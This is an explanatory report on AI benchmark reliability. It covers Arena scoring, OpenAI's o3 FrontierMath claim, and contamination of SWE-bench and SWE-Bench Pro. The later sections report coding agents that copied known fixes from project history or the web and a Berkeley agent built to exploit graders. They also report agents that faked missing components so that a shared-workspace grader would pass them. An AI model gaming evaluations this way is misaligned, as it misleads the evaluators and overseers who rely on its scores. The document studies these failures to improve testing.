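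Arena also changed how it calculates scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that popular models don't dominate the results. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In 2025 its policy was still to show high-scoring models more often, but by April 2026 Arena said that models typically had an equal chance of being shown, with exceptions for new and leading models.

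The auditors' two most important recommendations were to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena had adopted neither by October 2026. Under its current policy, Arena won't stop testing a public model once it has started, and it publishes the result. But a developer can still withdraw an unreleased model, whose results Arena shares only with that developer. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these tests.

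Arena could remove the luck from a released model's score by counting only votes cast after the release. It showed that it can recalculate scores this way in July 2026, when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards. It did not explain the change. Its general policy doesn't require it to exclude pre-release votes for models that developers have tested privately.

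A reader who sees the "preliminary" label therefore knows that the developer tested the model anonymously, but not how many other variants it tried. With 1,000 votes per variant, publishing the best of even 50 equally good variants would raise the score by only about 25 points on average. A competitor should treat a new model's lead of 25 points or less as unproven until Arena removes the label.

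## OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath: 25 percent announced, about 10 percent measured

LMArena could rank the released Llama 4 within a week because Meta had published the weights, but OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, almost four months before the public could use it. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, of which earlier models had solved at most 2 percent. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the benchmark's makers measured its score at about 10 percent. By then, the public had also learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the answers.

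### The announcement and the retest

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and a specialist typically needs several hours to solve one. Each problem has a definite answer, often a large integer or an exact formula, so a computer can check it and guessing rarely works. Epoch AI keeps almost all the problems unpublished to prevent contamination. It sorts them by difficulty into Tiers 1 to 3 and added a harder Tier 4 in 2025.

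OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024. Its chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, shows o3 scoring 25.2 percent on FrontierMath and the previous best model 2.0 percent. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, reports that the result shocked Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, which built the test. According to the essay, Glazer expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the Olympiad.

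Almost nobody could check the 25 percent score when OpenAI announced it. Willison, who took notes during the announcement, recorded that OpenAI was opening o3 only to researchers who wanted to help with safety testing. OpenAI released a model called o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch AI published its own result, which Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported as close to 10 percent. OpenAI's newer and smaller o4-mini scored 15 to 19 percent.

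Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems, the number OpenAI probably used, has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and a score of 10 percent on Epoch AI's 290 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap is about four times the standard error of the difference, which is 3.7 points.

### What could have caused the gap

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page documenting Epoch AI's testing method, lists three possible explanations for the gap: a different set of problems, more test-time compute, or a more powerful program around the model. OpenAI has confirmed a fourth difference, in the model itself.

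Harder problems could explain part of the gap between the two scores, but not all of it. OpenAI may have used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025, and the added ones could have been harder. A model that solves 25.2 percent of 180 problems has solved about 45. (One run can't produce exactly 25.2 percent of 180, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.) If the 290 included the same 180, and o3 failed all of the other 110, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16 percent, which is more than the roughly 10 percent Epoch AI measured.

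The evidence that the model changed comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. It tested the preview version of o3 in December 2024 and the released version in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that users would not get as much test-time compute as the preview had.

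The preview scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at its lower compute setting and 88 percent at the higher one. The released model scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium effort. At medium effort it failed to return seven of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. Seven more correct answers would have raised its score only to 60 percent. At high effort it returned just 37 answers, too few for a usable score.

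The two versions performed very differently on ARC-AGI-1, but the drop may not be the same size in mathematics. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. Some of the fall from 76 percent could be due to this difference in training.

More compute is the explanation with the best direct support. Glazer, replying to the essay, wrote that OpenAI had obtained its FrontierMath results with drastically longer reasoning time than users could get, and that the model often used the extra time to find and correct its mistakes. It is harder to say how many points the extra compute added. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the o3 preview's higher setting used 172 times as much compute on the ARC puzzles as the lower one and scored 12 points higher.

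Epoch AI's limit on answer length probably lowered the score less. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), a researcher raised the limit tenfold for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and its score rose from 25 to 29 percent. GPT-5 had reached the old limit of 100,000 tokens on only 3 percent of the problems. But a higher limit doesn't make a model think longer if its settings make it stop early, so this experiment may understate how much OpenAI could gain by choosing its own settings.

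There is little evidence about the surrounding program because Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. Tools can change which problems a model solves. Over 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection had solved. Yet it averaged 27 percent on a single run, about the same as GPT-5 without web search.

### The same gap with o3-mini

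OpenAI also reported a much higher FrontierMath score for its smaller o3-mini than Epoch AI measured. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, set to high effort and told to use Python, had solved over 32 percent of the problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI measured 11 percent. Access to Python alone can't explain the difference, because Epoch AI's setup also lets models run Python code.

The choice of problems also cannot explain the gap between OpenAI's 32 percent for o3-mini and Epoch AI's 11 percent. If o3-mini had solved 32 percent of the original 180 problems and none of the others in Epoch AI's set, it would still have scored 20 percent on that set. OpenAI also reported 28 percent on the hardest of the three tiers, so even a test made up entirely of hard problems should have given a score well above 11 percent under OpenAI's conditions. Epoch AI, by contrast, found a much higher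 success rate on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the compute, the surrounding program and the model version. A mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark concluded from Glazer's remarks that OpenAI had probably reported the score of its best internal version, while Epoch AI had tested the public one. "Internal version" could mean different weights or the same weights with much more time per problem. A score from either would mislead a customer, since neither was on sale. The distinction matters more to a rival government, because OpenAI could use a costly setting for its own research long before it offered one to the public.

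Extra compute and the change of model most likely explain most of the o3 gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 15-point gap each one accounts for, because that would require running the preview model under both sets of conditions, and OpenAI never released that model.

### Announcing a model before anyone can test it

Because OpenAI announced its score before releasing the model, the record stood for nearly four months without an independent replication. Testing the released model could not show whether the original claim had been true, because the released model was not the version OpenAI had tested. A developer can cause this problem unintentionally. Companies keep training a model between a preview and a release, and they have good commercial reasons to make the product cheaper and better at conversation. But they can avoid the problem by waiting until release to announce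 scores, or by letting an outsider test the model before the announcement.

OpenAI let ARC Prize run the o3 preview on puzzles that ARC Prize had not made public, and ARC Prize announced the result at the same event. The result is independent evidence that the preview was unusually capable at puzzles, but it doesn't show how capable the preview was at research mathematics. Epoch AI later got similar access and tested GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath before the model's release in 2026, so readers had an outside measurement from the start.

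A rival reading the December 2024 announcement could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had a system that far outperformed earlier ones when it used a lot of computing power, but the rival had no basis for assuming that the product OpenAI later sold as o3 would score 25 percent.

### Who owned the questions

OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the arrangement. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except that it would receive only the questions for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

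Readers didn't know this when the benchmark appeared. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November 2024 launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that much, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so systematically.

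The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, had apologised and said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to use the problems in training. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, on how OpenAI had presented o3.

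Besiroglu also cited a safeguard, a holdout set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. The set could help check future scores, but not the December score, because it wasn't ready. Epoch AI and Glazer both said that the 50-problem set was still unfinished. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

Glazer's view fits the later scores. OpenAI had most of the solutions, yet its released o3 and o3-mini solved only about a tenth of the problems in Epoch AI's tests. Models that had memorised those solutions should have scored far higher than that, and higher than the announced 25 percent too.

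The verbal promise still left OpenAI room to use the benchmark without training on it, for example by testing many versions of a model on it and developing the ones that scored highest. That would raise the score for the same reason that choosing the best of many variants did on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders can't verify this, but the benchmark was only weeks old when OpenAI announced o3, which left little time for such use.

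### Later models on problems OpenAI could not see

A holdout lets Epoch AI look for signs that OpenAI's access has helped its models. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones, the company may have trained on the first group or used it to steer development. The comparison works only if the two groups are about equally hard.

Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models. By 2026 OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and only the questions for the other 53. In Tier 4 it had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and no access to the other 20. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (GPT-5 Pro), *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (GPT-5.2 Pro) and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (GPT-5.4 Pro).

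| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. But the held-out problems may just be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. The three results also aren't independent evidence, because the models faced the same 48 problems.

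By contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the Tiers 1 to 3 problems for which OpenAI had the solutions than on those for which it didn't. Epoch AI found the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the test would probably miss an advantage of five or even ten points. It is good evidence against wholesale memorisation but weak evidence against subtler help. These comparisons also don't cover the December 2024 preview, though they make it less likely that OpenAI was routinely training on the answers.

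### How long the claim misled

A released model matched the announced figure within ten months. By October 2025, Epoch AI had measured GPT-5 at 25 percent with its standard limit on answer length and 29 percent with the higher limit. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50 percent on the same tiers the following year.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the audit led Epoch AI to address errors in 42 percent of the problems, when it had originally estimated that 7 percent were faulty. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, so the old percentages probably understated what models could do. The errors don't explain the o3 gap, because OpenAI and Epoch AI had both used the uncorrected problems.

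Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version at its launch, with 88 percent on Tier 4. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the problems, so a model could evidently score that high without it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 97.6 percent for the new model, or 40 of the 41 private problems left in the tier. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

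OpenAI also reported this score itself, on a test that it funded and still has privileged access to, and its table gives each model's best result at any effort setting. Astra beat Fable 5 by four problems, which is too few to rule out chance. But other evidence supports OpenAI's claim to be ahead in mathematics. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had set a record on Epoch AI's combined scale for mathematics.

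Epoch AI has since created a test whose answers no developer can have in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) consists of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, and it requires models to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent. As Epoch AI points out, solutions will eventually enter training data, but a model trained only on text written before then cannot have learned them.

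For forecasting AI progress, the December 2024 claim was more premature than wrong, and readers who dismissed it because of the funding scandal would have been badly surprised by the next two years. But for a government measuring the gap between countries, a ten-month error is serious. It is longer than China's average lag, which Epoch AI puts at seven months. If an analyst recorded that American models reached 25 percent in December 2024 and then waited for a public Chinese model to do the same, the analyst would be comparing an American laboratory's most expensive experiment with a Chinese product. This could add up to ten months to the apparent American lead.

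## SWE-bench Verified: when the test is in the training data

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions come from public websites that every developer can read. With FrontierMath, the main worry was OpenAI's special access, because Epoch AI kept nearly all of the problems off the internet. For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of how well models write software. OpenAI, which had created it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In July OpenAI also withdrew its support for the replacement it had recommended.

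### How the benchmark works

Many programmers share their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project and its history of changes in a repository. Users report a fault by opening an "issue". To fix it, a programmer submits a set of code changes called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is then graded by hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The rest already pass and are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit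 only if every test passes.

Some SWE-bench tasks were vague, or had tests that failed correct patches. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers checking each task independently. The 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI describes them as mainly simple bugs in a small number of well-known projects.

Removing the benchmark's own files from the training data wouldn't be enough to prevent accidental contamination. Once maintainers merge a fix, it stays in later copies of the project, and people describe it in release notes and discussions. To be safe, an AI developer would have to leave out almost everything written about these projects since the fixes, which would make its model worse at ordinary programming.

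### What OpenAI found

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. One, for example, required a function name that the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

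The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the 59.4 percent as a share of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had audited only tasks that were difficult for its model. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84 percent, so the best models had very little room left to improve legitimately. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, some of which may have tests that let wrong patches pass.

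OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which later version of the software had introduced the setting. Memory could have raised GPT-5.2's score by up to 6.2 points on these 31 tasks alone. It is hard to say how much of this knowledge was illegitimate, since a good programmer who used the software would also have read its release notes.

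OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to get a model to reproduce what it had memorized. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description in some cases, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do so. A second AI judge checked whether GPT-5's prompts had included too much of the answer in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

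This is good evidence that all three developers had trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can use the results to correct the scores or tell which was inflated most.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals look better, especially those with open-weight models. That is possible, but OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model. Readers can't check most of the audit, though, because OpenAI described only two of the flawed tasks and didn't publish its verdicts on the rest.

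### How to test a model for contamination

Outsiders rarely see a developer's training data, so they usually have to infer contamination from the model's answers. One way is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and see whether the model does worse on them.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. The company Scale AI had people write the 1,205 new problems without help from AI. The researchers then compared the two sets on measures such as the number of steps in a solution and how well people did.

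Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families showed a drop at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop, which suggests that the new problems weren't simply harder. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions also tended to drop more (squared rank correlation 0.36). The worst-affected models still solved many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic as well as memorized some answers. The paper's first draft put the largest drop at 13 points, so the size of the effect depends on details of the comparison.

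Matching questions are much harder to write for software. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a later coding benchmark with a public part and another part based on private code from start-ups. GPT-5 scored 23.1 percent on the public part and 14.9 percent on the private one. Contamination could explain the difference, but the start-ups' code may just be harder to work on.

Another way is to look for memorised text directly, by giving a model the start of a question and asking it to continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reasoning or Memorization?* after other researchers had found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when they were rewarded at random during training. The test has four steps:

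1. Take each question in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, and cut it off after 60 percent of its text.
2. Have the model write the rest.
3. Count how often its continuation matches the missing text exactly, and how often it gives the right answer to the question it has only partly seen.
4. Repeat the test with a different model, and with questions published after the first model's release.

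Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 percent of the questions and answered 53.6 percent correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the text for 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model had no exact matches.

Some questions have only one natural ending, which a model could guess, but if guessing explained Qwen's result, Llama should have done much better. The test can't show that Alibaba put the questions in the training data deliberately, since MATH-500's problems had been on the internet for years. It also doesn't measure how many points Qwen gained from them. And a model that can't complete the questions may still have seen them in training, because it may have trained on reworded copies or learned not to recite text.

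A third check is to compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ended. If the model has learned a test's answers, its score should fall on the newer tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) applies this idea to software with a program that keeps collecting new tasks from GitHub. Its comparison with SWE-bench Verified suggested that contamination may have inflated some models' scores.

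A lower score on newer tasks can be a false alarm, because the tasks may have become harder. To allow for this, a tester can compare the suspect model, A, with a model B whose training data ended before either set of tasks appeared:

$$\text{suspicious drop} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose model A's score falls from 75 percent on older tasks to 60 percent on newer ones, while model B's falls from 50 to 42. The newer tasks are probably harder, since B also did worse on them, so only seven of A's 15 lost points suggest that it trained on the older tasks. Even those seven may be due to chance. If a model scores about 75 percent on 500 old tasks and is then tested on 100 new ones, chance is an unlikely explanation only if its score falls by more than about nine points. This comparison also depends on knowing when a model's training data ended,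 which developers of private models don't always disclose.

Researchers can measure contamination more directly if they have the training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found a gap of 32 to 62.5 percent between models' performance on the questions most and least similar to their training data. Common types of question may also be easier, so some of that gap may reflect ordinary practice rather than contamination.

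Developers also run their own checks and have started to disclose problems in footnotes. Ganhotra found that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic also said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, but both companies still published the scores.

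### The replacement lasted five months

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI had designed the tasks to be longer and more varied, and had chosen projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on them. OpenAI found some contamination there too using its questioning method, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

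By July the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI had audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

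The flaws were similar to the earlier ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in one task, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. That roughly agrees with OpenAI's figure, which also includes tasks that were too easy to pass.

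Given these numbers, the top score of 80.3 percent looks suspicious. OpenAI's engineers judged lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. In about another 25 percent, the flaws would mostly cause correct patches to fail, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly might score around 75 percent. Models can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, but the higher score suggests that some of them also remembered the answers or found them during the test.

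### Agents that looked up the answer

A coding agent can run commands while it works, so it can cheat even if the solution wasn't in its training data. Each task comes with a copy of the project, and some copies in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro included the project's later history, where an agent could find the official fix and copy it. An agent with internet access could also find the fix on GitHub.

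Careful testers run the model without network access or any project history from after the issue, as in the setup described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the later history from their own copies, but people who had downloaded the old copies could keep using them.

In May 2026 the start-up Datacurve reported that Claude models had passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by reading the answers in the project history, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to make SWE-Bench Pro look bad. But Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, found the same behaviour and measured its effect.

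Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts, mostly from the web. Cursor then removed the project history, restricted internet access and reran both SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers other programming languages.

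| Benchmark and model | Original score | Score with history and web closed off | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual: Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual: GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
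| Multilingual: Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the results more believable. But Cursor also has a private benchmark to promote, and Jain recommends tests of that kind.

The corrections change comparisons between models as well as individual scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the leaks cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from about 15 points to six. Composer 2.5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 before the correction and behind it afterwards. A competitor using the original scores would have overestimated Anthropic's rate of progress on this test by more than a factor of two.

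The models also seem to have looked up many answers that they could have worked out. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percent of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, yet Opus 4.8's score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. In a different test, Scale AI's engineers found that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. It still passed 237 of them after the engineers blocked the site.

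The size of the effect also depends on the instructions. Cursor saw more attempts to find the answer when it told the model to work without stopping. A sensible programmer might also search the web for an existing fix, but readers take the score as a measure of how well a model solves new bugs, for which no fix exists yet.

### When outsiders reran the developers' tests

These problems don't mean developers invented their scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, reran several models on SWE-Bench Pro after removing the project history and blocking GitHub. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' figures. CAIS ran OpenAI's models both in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, and in a plain setup where the model could only type commands.

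| Model | Developer's score | Independent score in Codex | Independent score in the plain setup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (xhigh) | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (xhigh) | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

With 731 tasks and scores near 55 percent, chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to about five points between two independent runs. All three of OpenAI's scores are within that margin when compared with the Codex results, and so are both of Anthropic's. CAIS gave Opus 4.6 a higher score than Anthropic did.

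The choice of program mattered much more for the small models. GPT-5.4 mini lost 12 points when CAIS moved it from Codex to the plain setup. An outsider who had used only the plain setup might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the score by 16 points.

CAIS therefore confirmed that these models scored about what their developers reported. But about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the models may have reproduced some answers from their training data.

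### Agents that fooled the grader

An agent can sometimes pass a test by interfering with the program that grades it. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to look for weaknesses that allow this in eight benchmarks for AI agents. It scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld, without solving any of the tasks.

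The Berkeley agent's scores show that an agent's perfect score on these benchmarks didn't prove skill unless someone had also read the record of what it did. Because the Berkeley agent was built only to exploit the graders, its scores aren't evidence that any developer's model had cheated in this way.

Ordinary models sometimes interfere with grading. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro that Scale AI and Reflection AI released in October. When some agents couldn't download a software component they needed, they made a fake one outside their patch. The old grader ran in the same workspace as the agent, so it would have accepted the fakes. The new one applies the patch to a clean copy of the project, where those attempts failed. Agents did this in only a handful of tasks, so it would have changed scores much less than looking up answers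 did.

The team also repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. That is twice as many as OpenAI had called broken, but 223 of the repairs changed only the files used for grading. After an engineer rewrote an unclear instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original version or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2 percent. The flaws had evidently caused capable systems to fail some tasks, as well as inflating scores. Dan and colleagues looked at 18 tasks that every system had failed before the instructions were repaired, and the leading systems now all solved 15 of them. But the repairs and their solutions have been public for longer than these models have existed, so an agent could still recall an answer from training, even though the new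 rules stop it from looking one up during the test.

### What replaced the replacement

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions. After the switch, The Decoder reported, GPT-5.5 running in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Artificial Analysis's harder selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

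Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says that the firm replaced DeepSWE in October with FrontierCode, a benchmark with unpublished tasks from the AI coding company Cognition. FrontierCode gives an attempt no credit if the agent looked up the original solution. It also grades whether a maintainer would merge the patch, which is a stricter standard than passing the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grading. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

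New tasks also reveal differences between models that the old ones no longer show. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models five times each on 100 tasks that working engineers wrote from scratch for large projects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0 percent, compared with 99.1 and 94.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Pigott chose the new tasks for their difficulty and scored them differently, so the drop isn't evidence that the models had memorised the older benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra, which had trailed Fable 5.1 by two points on V2, led it by 17 points on the new tasks. A government that relied on the older test would have thought the two models were almost equally good at programming.

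Developers have also begun to write private tests. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Keeping a test private makes contamination less likely, but competitors cannot verify the result. As a compromise, Pigott published 24 of the 100 tasks so that others could judge their quality, and kept the other 76 secret.

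## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores under two test setups

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. It scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the benchmark's standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified both scores, but which company is ahead depends on which score is used.

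### What the model could remember

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a simple two-dimensional game without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by making moves. The score depends on how far the model gets and how many moves it needs compared with human players, so a score of 70 percent doesn't mean the model finished 70 percent of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

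ARC Prize explained the two setups in September, when it tested the previous version of the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. If the record gets too long, the system condenses it, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

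GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard setup, in a run that cost about $26,000, and 99.9 percent in the adapted setup, in a run that cost about $19,000. More test-time compute had probably helped OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, but here the higher-scoring run cost less. The adapted setup was cheaper at all six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried. On the games that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49 percent fewer tokens in the adapted one, presumably because it didn't have to work out the game again before every move.

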